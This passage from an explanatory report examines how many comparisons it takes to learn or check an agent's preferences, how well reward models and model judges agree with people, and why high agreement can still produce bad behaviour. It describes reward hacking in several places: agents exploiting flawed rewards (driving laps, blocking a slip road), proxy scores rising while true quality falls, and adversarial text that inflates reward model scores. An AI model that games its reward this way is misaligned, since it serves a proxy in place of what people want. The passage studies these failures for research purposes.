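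The method assumes that the tester can construct a pair with any combination of features. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that people may find such artificial options hard to interpret. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) allow only trajectories that the agent has produced, because people may be unable to judge anything too unfamiliar. This restriction rules out some of the questions that would halve the range.

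The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) needs even fewer comparisons because the person reports how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another, as a number between 0 and 1, instead of only choosing one. The researchers use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert this number into a gap in value, treating the number as an exact measure of strength rather than a probability. They prove that, in the best case, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover a reward that is a weighted sum of p features.

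The parcel robot has two features, so three trajectories are enough. Suppose its owner reports a strength of 0.982 for the corridor over the short way and 0.9975 for the short way over staying put. These convert to gaps of 4 and 6. The first gap gives a vase weight of −4, and the second then gives a door weight of 10. The three trajectories can't all reach the door, because the door weight would then cancel out of the gaps.

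Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that in practice people usually don't know whether the reward is a weighted sum or which comparisons to choose, so a dataset should contain significantly more than p + 1 comparisons. The answers also have to be extremely precise. If the owner rounded the two strengths to 0.98 and 0.99, the gaps would be 3.9 and 4.6, and the short way would be 54% of the way from staying put to the corridor instead of 60%.

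### Predicting answers and recovering weights

A tester may be able to predict a person's answers without knowing their weights. Ge and colleagues show that when the tester is given random pairs instead of choosing them, prediction can be easy while recovering the weights is impossible, even if the person never makes a mistake.

To predict answers, the tester collects the person's answers to random pairs, finds any weights that fit them, and uses those weights on new pairs from the same source. The number of pairs needed grows no faster than

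(m + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where m is the number of features, ε is the share of new pairs that the tester is willing to get wrong, and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse predictor than that. Going from 10% wrong predictions to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many answers. The method works because bad weights rarely survive many random questions. Weights that give the wrong answer on 1% of pairs have a 37% chance of fitting 100 random answers, but less than a 1% chance of fitting 500. The number of features matters because the tester has to rule out every set of bad weights, and more features allow more of them.

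Even then, the weights may still be unknown. Suppose the two features are parcels delivered and vases left intact, and that in every pair one run is better on both counts. Everyone with positive weights will choose that run, so the tester can predict every answer without asking. But a person who cares almost entirely about parcels gives the same answers as one who cares almost entirely about vases. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can recover the weights from pairs like these, however many the person answers.

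A tester who chooses the pairs avoids this problem by asking about trade-offs, such as one more parcel delivered against one more broken vase. The result also doesn't apply to random pairs that involve varied trade-offs, which do narrow down the weights, but slowly. Suppose avoiding a broken vase is worth between 0 and 1 deliveries, and each question tests whether it is worth more or less than a random value in that range. After 200 questions, the remaining range would be about 0.01 wide on average. A tester who chose the values would get a narrower range with seven questions. A random question helps only if its value falls inside the remaining range, which becomes less likely as the range shrinks.

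Brown and colleagues are more optimistic about random comparisons. They cite a result that random comparisons shrink the region of possible weights exponentially fast, so a tester needs only a logarithmic number of them. This requires each comparison to remove about the same share of the remaining region, which doesn't happen in the vase example.

Predicting answers is enough if future pairs will come from the same source as the original ones. Designing a test for a new building requires knowing the weights, because the building may involve trade-offs that never appeared in the original pairs.

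### When the person makes mistakes

Ge and colleagues guard against wrong answers in a binary search by repeating each question and taking the majority answer, although a real person may just remember what they said the first time. The number of repetitions needed depends on how far apart the options are in value. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the majority of three independent answers is right at least 95% of the time when the gap is 2. Reaching 95% takes 11 answers when the gap is 1 and more than 1,000 when it is 0.1. For small gaps, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

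Ge and colleagues repeat each question only a set number of times. If the majority answer is still unclear by then, the true weights are probably close to the boundary that the question tests. The tester can stop searching in that direction, because the near-tie shows where the weights are closely enough.

Mistakes also make it harder to predict what the person truly prefers. Ge and colleagues prove that if answers approach a coin flip as the gap shrinks, as they do under Bradley–Terry, no method can predict preferences efficiently for every source of pairs, because a source might supply only near-ties. They also prove that efficient prediction is possible when the pairs are well spread out.

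For recovering weights, mistakes that follow a known formula can help, since they reveal the gap in value even when one option is better on every feature. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound for this case. With n answers and d features, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to

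√((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers. Without mistakes, and with chosen questions, it takes only about one more question per feature.

Their bound measures error only in directions where the compared pairs differ. If every recording of the parcel robot ends at the door, the bound can be tiny even when the estimated door weight is completely wrong. More recordings of the same kind won't correct the estimate.

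Wang and colleagues ask how many questions a person must answer while an agent is being trained. An agent may need millions of runs, so asking about each one would be exhausting. Their method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. After each run, the program checks whether these functions give the run similar values. If they do, training continues without a question. Otherwise, the person compares the run with a fixed reference run several times, and the program removes the functions that no longer fit the answers.

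The number of questions then depends on how complicated the reward function might be and how precise it has to be, not on how many runs the agent needs. For a weighted sum, it grows at most roughly with the square of the number of features, for a given precision. But the bound is no use for planning a study, because it also includes the factor 1/α², where α is the slope of the choice curve at its flattest point. If the values of two runs can differ by as much as 10 and β is 1, this factor alone is nearly 500 million. When the gap is that large, people almost always choose the same run, so their answers give very little information about its exact size.

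### Gaps in value and links between comparisons

One set of comparisons can be much more informative than another of the same size. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) traces this difference to two properties, which it calls margin and connectivity.

The margin is the gap in value between two options. An estimate puts them in the right order as long as its error about the gap is smaller than the gap. If the estimated gaps for the parcel robot may be off by up to 3, the tester can trust that the short way ranks above staying put, where the true gap is 6, but not that the two-vase route does, where the true gap is 2.

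Connectivity is how well the comparisons link the outcomes together. The comparisons can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each outcome and a line between any two that the person has compared. If the person compares deliveries only with other deliveries, and failures only with other failures, the diagram falls into two separate parts. Without features to link the parts, more comparisons within each part cannot show whether a delivery with a broken vase is better than staying put. A single comparison between the parts helps, but a mistake in that answer shifts every delivery relative to every failure.

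When features link the outcomes, connectivity depends on the feature direction in which the compared pairs differ least. This is why the door weight can't be learned when every recording ends at the door, since the pairs then never differ on that feature.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two properties in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of new pairs that the learned scores rank correctly:

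accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity).

This holds for any k above 0, so we can choose the k that gives the strongest guarantee. C is smaller when there are more answers and larger when the possible score functions are more complicated. A tester with poor connectivity can compensate with more answers, but if most pairs are near-ties, the first term is small for any useful k.

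In a test on 16 artificial items with known true scores, spreading the scores out evenly without changing their order made the ranking easier to learn, especially from small samples. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

The researchers also trained four scoring models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different collection of comparisons between written responses. They tested all four on new pairs from one of the collections, UltraFeedback.

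| Training collection | Average gap in learned score | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight points although every model had the same number of training pairs. SHP did better than the two safety-focused collections despite its smaller gaps, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But four collections are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The correct answers for the test came from another reward model, not from people.

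Increasing the gaps between compared answers can reduce connectivity. Developers often generate N answers to a prompt and pair the best with either the worst or a random one from the same batch. A follow-up paper, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), shows that a larger N widens the gaps but leaves fewer comparisons involving middling answers. The chosen answer comes from the top 30% of possible answers about half the time when N = 2 and 94% of the time when N = 8. The paper recommends a large N when judgements are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the main constraint.

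### Random spot checks

A tester can also check an agent without assuming anything about features, weights or consistency. The tester draws pairs at random, asks both the person and the agent to compare each pair, and counts the disagreements.

If the agent and the human agree on all of 299 independent pairs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 1% of such pairs. An agent that disagreed on exactly 1% would have a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance of agreeing on all 299, which is just under 5%. The number of pairs needed doesn't depend on how many outcomes there are. A tester who wants to allow one disagreement has to decide this in advance and use 473 pairs.

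Good agents often fail this test. An agent that disagrees on 0.5% of pairs is well within the limit, but it has a 78% chance of disagreeing at least once in 299 pairs. The person's mistakes make failure even more likely. If they give the wrong answer to 5% of questions, an agent that shares their values perfectly has about a one in 4.6 million chance of matching all 299 answers.

When some disagreement is inevitable, it makes more sense to estimate the rate of agreement. The usual formula for the number of pairs is

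n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the expected rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If agreement is around 80% and the tester wants to know it to within 3 percentage points, they need about 683 pairs.

Both numbers apply only to the distribution the pairs came from. Suppose one pair in a thousand involves a blocked corridor. There is a 74% chance that none of the 299 pairs involves one, so an agent that always gets the blocked corridor wrong will often pass. The statistical claim is still correct, because the agent disagrees on less than 1% of pairs. A tester who knows the owner's weights can instead choose to ask about the blocked corridor.

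Random checks can't establish perfect alignment either. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions is enough if the tester assumes nothing about the agent, because an agent that acts at random always has some chance of choosing the right action every time.

### Two environments for every environment

Under much stronger assumptions, Brown and colleagues prove that a test with two queries can certify an agent in infinitely many environments. These environments share the same states and rewards for being in them, but may differ in which actions are available and where those actions lead. The proof assumes that the tester knows the person's reward for every state and can build any test environment.

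The test is a version of the lottery method of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The tester rescales the person's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each of the other states, the agent can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best or worst state. For a state worth 0.49, the person would gamble if the chance of reaching the best state were above 49% and stay if it were below.

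The tester builds two environments that differ only in these chances. With a tolerance of t, the chance of reaching the best state from state s is

value of s − t in the first environment,

value of s + t in the second environment,

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. The agent passes if it stays in every state in the first environment and gambles in every state in the second. Its own value for each state, rescaled in the same way, must then be within t of the person's.

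The island world shows how strict this is. The person's weights of 50 for the goal, −1 for path and −50 for water give path a value of 0.49. With t = 0.01, the agent must stay on the path when the chance of reaching the goal is 48% and gamble when it is 50%. The agent with weights of 20, −2 and −10 passed the two-comparison test for the island, but it values path at only 0.27, so it would gamble at 48% and fail. It behaves well on the island, where no such gamble exists, but not in every environment with the same states.

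An agent that passes misjudges each step of any plan by at most t. It may undervalue the best plan by t per step and overvalue another by t per step, so the plan it chooses can be worse by up to 2t per step. With t = 0.01, its regret is at most 2% of the highest possible return. Brown and colleagues set t at ε(1 − γ)/2, which keeps the regret within ε on the rescaled rewards. The test can also fail an agent whose regret is within this limit. For example, an agent that overvalues one state by 0.015 and values all the others correctly has a regret of at most 1.5%, but it will refuse the gamble in that state in the second environment.

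The phrase "two queries" is misleading, because the agent must answer each query with a complete policy covering every state. With 100 states, the agent has to make 98 choices in each environment, or 196 in total. The fair comparison is with an earlier result on learning an agent's rewards instead of checking them, which also counts complete policies. Learning the rewards takes a number of policies that grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required, while checking them always takes two.

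The person's share of the work may be even larger. If they can't state their rewards, the tester has to find the value of each of the 98 states by adjusting a gamble until the person is indifferent. Halving the range six times locates a value to within 0.01, so the person would answer 588 questions, plus those needed to find the best and worst states.

The proof also assumes that the agent is rational and isn't indifferent between all states. An indifferent agent could happen to stay everywhere in the first environment and gamble everywhere in the second. Few testers can build a world in which a robot either stays in one state forever or jumps to the best one with a probability of exactly 48%. For a short list of real buildings, Brown and colleagues suggest combining the inequalities from all of them into a single test. For the parcel robot, the building with the trolley gives every inequality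 that the building without it gives, so two comparisons cover both buildings.

### Numbers for each aim

The numbers for features and states below use the examples above.

| Aim | Who answers | Main assumptions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 100 outcomes | Person | Consistent, no mistakes, no known structure | At least 525 comparisons in the worst case; 573 are enough |
| Check a ranking of 100 outcomes | Agent | Consistent, ranking already known | 99 comparisons |
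| Rank 100 outcomes with two features | Person | Weighted sum, no mistakes, chosen pairs | 14 comparisons |
| Find five weights to within 0.01 | Person | Weighted sum, no mistakes, any pair can be built | 32 to 40 comparisons |
| Find p weights exactly | Person | Weighted sum, exact strengths of preference | p + 1 well-chosen trajectories in the best case |
| Predict answers to random pairs | Person | Weighted sum, no mistakes, new pairs from the same source | Grows with the number of features and with 1 ÷ error rate |
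| Halve the error in estimated weights | Person | Bradley–Terry mistakes, sufficiently varied pairs | Four times as many comparisons |
| Show that disagreement is below 1% | Both | Independent random pairs, 95% confidence | 299 agreements in a row |
| Estimate agreement near 80% to within 3 points | Both | Independent random pairs, 95% confidence | About 683 pairs |
| Certify an agent in every environment with the same 100 states and rewards | Agent | Rational agent, known rewards, purpose-built environments | Two complete policies, or 196 choices |

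## Does agreement on most pairs mean good behaviour?

Random spot checks measure how often an agent and a person agree. Developers usually grade reward models the same way, by the share of pairs they order correctly. They grade language models that judge other models' work like this too. Agents, reward models and language-model judges are all scorers, meaning they rank outcomes from better to worse.

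An agent pursues the available outcome that its scorer ranks highest. The agreement rate counts every pair equally, so it can be high even when the top of the ranking is wrong.

### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is the share of pairs that the person and the scorer put in the same order. Kendall's tau expresses the same count on a scale from −1 to 1:

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs they order alike and Q the number they order differently. If there are no ties, tau is twice the share minus 1. A scorer that guesses gets about half the pairs right and has a tau of about 0.

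The owner ranks five of the parcel robot's trajectories, from best to worst, as A (the corridor, worth 10), B (the short way, 6), E (two broken vases and a delivery, 2), C (staying put, 0) and D (a broken vase and no delivery, −4). These make ten pairs. The table shows three scorers and what a robot using each one would do if every route were open.

| Scorer's order, best first | Pairs ordered alike | Kendall's tau | Robot's choice | Regret |
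|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, E, D | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | A | 0 |
| B, A, E, C, D | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | B | 4 |
| A, D, C, E, B | 4 of 10 | −0.2 | A | 0 |

The first two scorers have the same agreement rate. The first misorders two poor outcomes that the robot would rarely have to choose between, while the second makes the robot break a vase on every ordinary delivery. The third agrees with the owner less often than random guessing would, but its robot does exactly what the owner wants until a trolley blocks the corridor, at which point it breaks the vase and gives up.

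Ties need an adjusted formula, called tau-b:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs that only the scorer ties and Y those that only the person ties. A robot with a door weight of 10 and a vase weight of 0 gives A, B and E the same value, and also ties C with D. It orders six pairs correctly and ties the other four, so its tau-b is 6/√(10 × 6), or 0.77. That is close to the 0.8 of the first scorer, although this robot has no reason to avoid vases.

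### A score for reward functions

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, grade reward functions for reinforcement learning with a tau-b score they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, and tau-b compares that ranking with the ranking by return under the reward function and its discount factor. The formula also works on separate pairwise choices, as in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), so the person doesn't have to produce a full ranking.

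The items can be gambles as well as single trajectories. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward function values a successful drive at 10, staying parked at 0 and a crash at −50. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. They assume a person would rather stay parked. The other five pairs match the person's order, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. But the one wrong pair determines whether a car that can't guarantee a safe trip sets out.

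The coefficient stays the same under positive rescaling and potential shaping, which don't affect behaviour. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, where Φ assigns a number to every state. Over an endless run these terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, so all trajectories from the same state shift by the same amount. Shaping can reverse the order of trajectories that start in different states, so the tester should compare trajectories with the same starting state.

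Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward function. They recruited 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning and used a small grid world in which an agent has to avoid going hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between two reward functions, sometimes with each function's coefficient shown. A choice counted as right if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better than agents trained on the other.

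Participants who saw only the reward functions chose correctly 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with an added plot of the rankings. Participants also reported less mental effort and tended to finish faster, but the difference in time wasn't statistically significant and didn't account for the time someone would need to rank the trajectories.

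This study is evidence that better agreement can go with better behaviour, because the researchers graded each choice by what trained agents did. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers ranked the 12 trajectories by the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, not by a human expert's judgement, and used the same measure to score the trained agents. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and might depend on things that the measure leaves out.

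In this grid world, coefficients calculated from 12 varied trajectories closely tracked those calculated from 1,200. That may not hold elsewhere. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to screen reward functions for a racing game, and found that it predicted which trained agents would be preferred only once the set of comparisons was large enough. The full set had 400 comparisons, but the project's design process collected at most 40, in rounds of 10, so the screening probably didn't help much. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has proved that reward functions with higher coefficients produce agents people like better.

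### How closely do current scorers match people?

EloEverything is a website that shows visitors two things, people or concepts, such as a bike lane and sliced bread, and asks which they rank higher. The site turns the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's ranking of 7,350 items, based on choices by 12,515 users, with the scores of ten publicly available reward models. Each model scored every item as an answer to a question asking for the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

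Kendall's tau between the models and the site's users averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a typical model ordered about 65% of pairs the way the users did. The models agreed with one another more, with an average tau of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. For the 100 items that users ranked lowest, tau between the models and the users was only 0.08.

Some of the errors were very large. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320th. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th for people and 5,913th for the models, and "Black people" ranked about 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models trained to avoid harmful text have learned to give lower scores to terms that can appear in it, whatever the context.

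The comparison is harsh on the models because the site's users saw pictures and don't represent the general public, and some items had appeared in only six comparisons. Reward models also usually learn from full responses rather than single words or phrases. But all ten models ranked between 2nd and 31st on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, so doing well on one collection of pairs didn't guarantee doing well on this one.

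Scorers do a little better on tasks closer to their normal work. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 votes from people who had asked two unnamed models to build the same website and tried both results. When the language model Gemini 3 Flash judged the sites from their code alone, it agreed with the voter 65.6% of the time. Adding a screenshot raised agreement to 67.6%, and also adding a recording of another model using the site raised it to 69.1%. The recordings did not improve agreement for a second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna. A reward model trained on about 20,000 earlier votes reached about 70%.

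The researchers removed ties, sites that didn't build and pairs with nearly identical code, so these figures don't cover every comparison a judge might face. Each pair has only one person's vote, so we can't tell how often two people would agree, or whether 70% agreement is near the limit for this task.

Developers sometimes rely on model judges after only a rough check of how well the judges agree with people. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) use such judges in *AgentLens* to review whole sessions with coding agents. Their impression from small, informal trials was that a judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but they leave a proper study to future work.

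### One wrong pair in a hundred

Suppose a scorer did far better than any of these, ranking 200 outcomes exactly as a person does except that it puts the worst one first. That outcome appears in 199 of the 19,900 pairs, so the scorer agrees with the person on 99% of pairs and has a tau of 0.98. An agent that uses this scorer and can bring about any of the 200 outcomes will choose the worst one every time.

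As with the blocked corridor, a random spot check could miss this, because 100 random pairs have a 37% chance of not including the misranked outcome.

The damage depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. Suppose the outcomes have true values from 0 to 199, and the scorer gets every value right except that of the worthless outcome, which it scores at 200. The agent draws some candidates at random and picks the one with the highest score.

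| Candidates considered | Average score | Average true value | Chance of choosing the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 134 | 132 | 1% |
| 13 | 187 | 174 | 6.5% |
| 50 | 197 | 147 | 25% |
| 100 | 199 | 99 | 50% |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

With k candidates, the average true value is k(200 − k)/(k + 1), which is highest when k is 13. Beyond that, searching more candidates keeps raising the score but lowers the average true value. A random pair corresponds to the top row, where the scorer looks excellent.

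Language models show the same rise and fall during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a model learning to answer medical questions, using a proxy score and a "gold" score that stood for real quality. Both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then began to fall and was lower at step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

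Christian and colleagues found such overrated answers directly, using a program that swaps pieces of text to raise a reward model's score. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring answers the program found began "PHD HERE Never measurable" and ended "This famous response WINS!" People would be unlikely to include such an answer in a set of test pairs.

A low enough error rate does rule out bad choices, but how low depends on the number of outcomes. If the scorer's favourite is really the person's jth choice, the scorer has put it above j − 1 better outcomes, so it has at least j − 1 pairs wrong. If it gets a share e of all the pairs among n outcomes wrong, then

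j − 1 ≤ e × n(n − 1)/2.

With 200 outcomes and an error rate of 0.1%, at most 19 pairs are wrong, so the agent's top choice is at worst the person's 20th choice. With an error rate of 1%, it could be the person's last choice. No error rate above zero is safe for lists of every length, because moving the worst outcome to the top changes only 2/n of the pairs in a list of n outcomes. For a million outcomes that is 0.0002%, and a language model can write far more than a million different answers.

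This bound assumes that the tester's error rate covers all pairs equally. If the pairs come from recordings in which the worst outcome hardly ever appears, the measured error can be close to zero even for a short list. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, describes the general problem. Accuracy measured on one distribution of answers doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training, because training moves the model to a different distribution that the reward model scores highly.

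Developers usually limit this movement by penalising a language model for drifting away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability in proportion to

starting probability × exp(score / λ).

Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it 3 points above every other answer. The trained model gives the bad answer 0.2% of the time with λ at 1, about 4% with λ at 0.5, and about 94% with λ at 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. A strong penalty limits both the effect of these errors and how much the model can improve.

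### Do more accurate scorers train better models?

The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) examined best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 answers, accuracy on the benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of training. The researchers used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very inaccurate reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well, raising the language model's average on nine tasks from 54 to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often gave no improvement, because their developers had built them from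 a different base model than the one being trained. Other benchmarks had the same weakness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark based on individual users' preferences correlated more closely with results in both uses.

One reason for the difference is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that a language model is likely to give. If these answers all get nearly the same score, the language model learns slowly, even if the order is perfect. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

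variance^(−1/3).

Shrinking the gaps to a tenth of their size cuts the variance to a hundredth, which makes this minimum time 4.6 times as long.

They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model in place of human judges. They first put all the reward models on the same scale, so that differences in variance didn't come from the size of the numbers alone. The table shows three of the reward models they trained and one they built to have perfect accuracy but small gaps.

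| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained half on each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on the standard dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answers. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models that include a deliberately extreme case, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

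Learning slowly is a milder failure than learning to do the wrong thing, and accuracy still protects against the second. Razin and colleagues found that when they trained for long enough with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off early and sometimes fell. They also point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for best-of-N sampling, because it gives the best candidate the highest score. This may partly explain why *RewardBench 2* found accuracy a better guide there.

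Chi and colleagues describe two reward models that agreed with voters at similar rates but had different effects when used to train other models. One read a website's code and agreed with voters 69.7% of the time. The other saw only recordings of the site in use and agreed at most 69.0% of the time. For training, the researchers used recordings made by clicking at random, which take fewer resources to make but tend to reduce agreement further.

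The model trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained on code, and 11.5% of its sites failed to build, compared with 18.7%. The websites were otherwise comparable in quality. Neither reward model had learned from failed builds, because the researchers had removed them from the votes, so the researchers had to penalise failed builds separately. The difference in failures could not be predicted from the reward models' agreement rates.

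### Drawing pairs from optimised behaviour

A tester can look for overrated outcomes by letting the agent find them. In the example with 200 outcomes, the tester could train the agent, see which outcome it chooses, and ask the person to compare it with any other. One correct answer would expose the error, which 100 random pairs might miss.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this approach to correct flawed reward functions. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with a reward function that a designer has written and trains an agent on it. A person then compares the agent's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A neural network learns a correction g from the answers, and the next agent trains on

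repaired reward = designer's reward + g.

The cycle then repeats with runs from the new agent. Only a few kinds of step may need correcting, so this can take fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward function.

Suppose the parcel robot's designer gives it 10 points for a delivery and, to keep it moving, 1 point for each lap of the lobby. The trained robot drives 40 laps without delivering anything and earns 40 points. The reference robot delivers the parcel by the corridor and earns 10. The owner prefers the delivery, so the reward function ranks this pair in the wrong order. The correction could fix that by adding more than 30 points to the delivery or subtracting points from the laps.

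Both changes fit the owner's answer, but the first would inflate the value of everything the reference robot does, including its mistakes. If the designer's reward ranks the pair in the wrong order, the method therefore penalises corrections to the preferred run, which favours taking points away from the laps. If the designer's reward already ranks the pair correctly, the method penalises corrections to both runs. These penalties fade over the rounds, in case the designer's reward is wrong in some other way.

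Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which the original reward function leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Flaw in the reward function | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
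| Controlling a group of cars near a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars can't join |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent visits a sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes |

After two rounds of corrections, agents trained on the repaired reward beat those from every alternative method on three of the four tasks and matched the best alternative on the motorway task. By the end, they matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and did better than the reference policy. The alternatives included learning a reward function from scratch and correcting the designer's reward with pairs chosen because the current estimates for them were uncertain. The results are averages over only three training runs, but on every task except the motorway, the advantage over each alternative was statistically significant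 in at least one round.

Both parts of the method contributed. With the ordinary training penalty for comparisons, the results were worse and less stable on all four tasks. Methods that used the new penalties but chose their pairs or trained their agents differently needed more comparisons to do as well, except on the motorway task.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, once another round no longer changes the agent's behaviour, the agent is at least as good as the reference policy. At that point, the agent's runs score as highly as any others under the repaired reward, which fits every answer the person has given, so the person can't have preferred any of the reference runs to the agent's. The proof requires error-free answers that follow the regret account, comparisons between every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and a reward function that fits all the answers.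 The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor, although in the experiments the method still matched or beat the alternatives with a random reference policy.

The experiments don't show how well this would work with real people, because a program answered all the questions, using the true reward and the Bradley–Terry model. The questions compared whole runs, and a single insulin run has 5,760 steps, so a person would need a summary of each run that included any harm the agent did. The method also has to let a badly trained agent act before anyone can compare its behaviour with something better. That is harmless in a simulator but could be unacceptable with real patients or traffic.

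A repaired reward can also fail when an agent trains on it for longer than it did during the repairs. Extra training gave the same or better results on the pandemic and motorway tasks, but on the insulin task it eventually made the agent worse. The comparisons had covered only the behaviour that shorter training produced, and longer training probably produced other behaviour that the reward overrated. A developer who plans to train for longer than the tester did should collect new comparisons along the way.

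## Do language models have an ordering that can be measured?

The tests for the parcel robot assume that the robot has one fixed set of weights. Nobody writes such weights into a language model, and its answer to a question can change from one attempt to the next. So a tester has to check that the model's choices follow an ordering before comparing that ordering with a person's. If the choices were random, or depended mostly on the wording of the question, no ranking of outcomes would predict them.

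In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for orderings in 23 language models, from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that the larger models have coherent preferences, some of them disturbing. All the models date from before 2025, and researchers who later studied newer models dispute that each has a single ordering.

### Asking a model to choose

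Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two of these at a time as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice, because the model has no way to call a tie or decline. Here, a model "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that it chooses that outcome more often.

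They usually gave the model each prompt ten times, then ten more times with the two options swapped. They took the share of answers favouring an outcome as the model's probability of choosing it. Asking about all 124,750 pairs this way would take about 2.5 million answers, so they began with a random selection of pairs. They then added pairs whose outcomes looked close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

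To turn the choices into utilities, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as varying from one comparison to the next. It describes the value of outcome x by a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The chooser draws one value from each outcome's curve and picks the outcome with the higher value, so

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

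where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The means supply the ordering.

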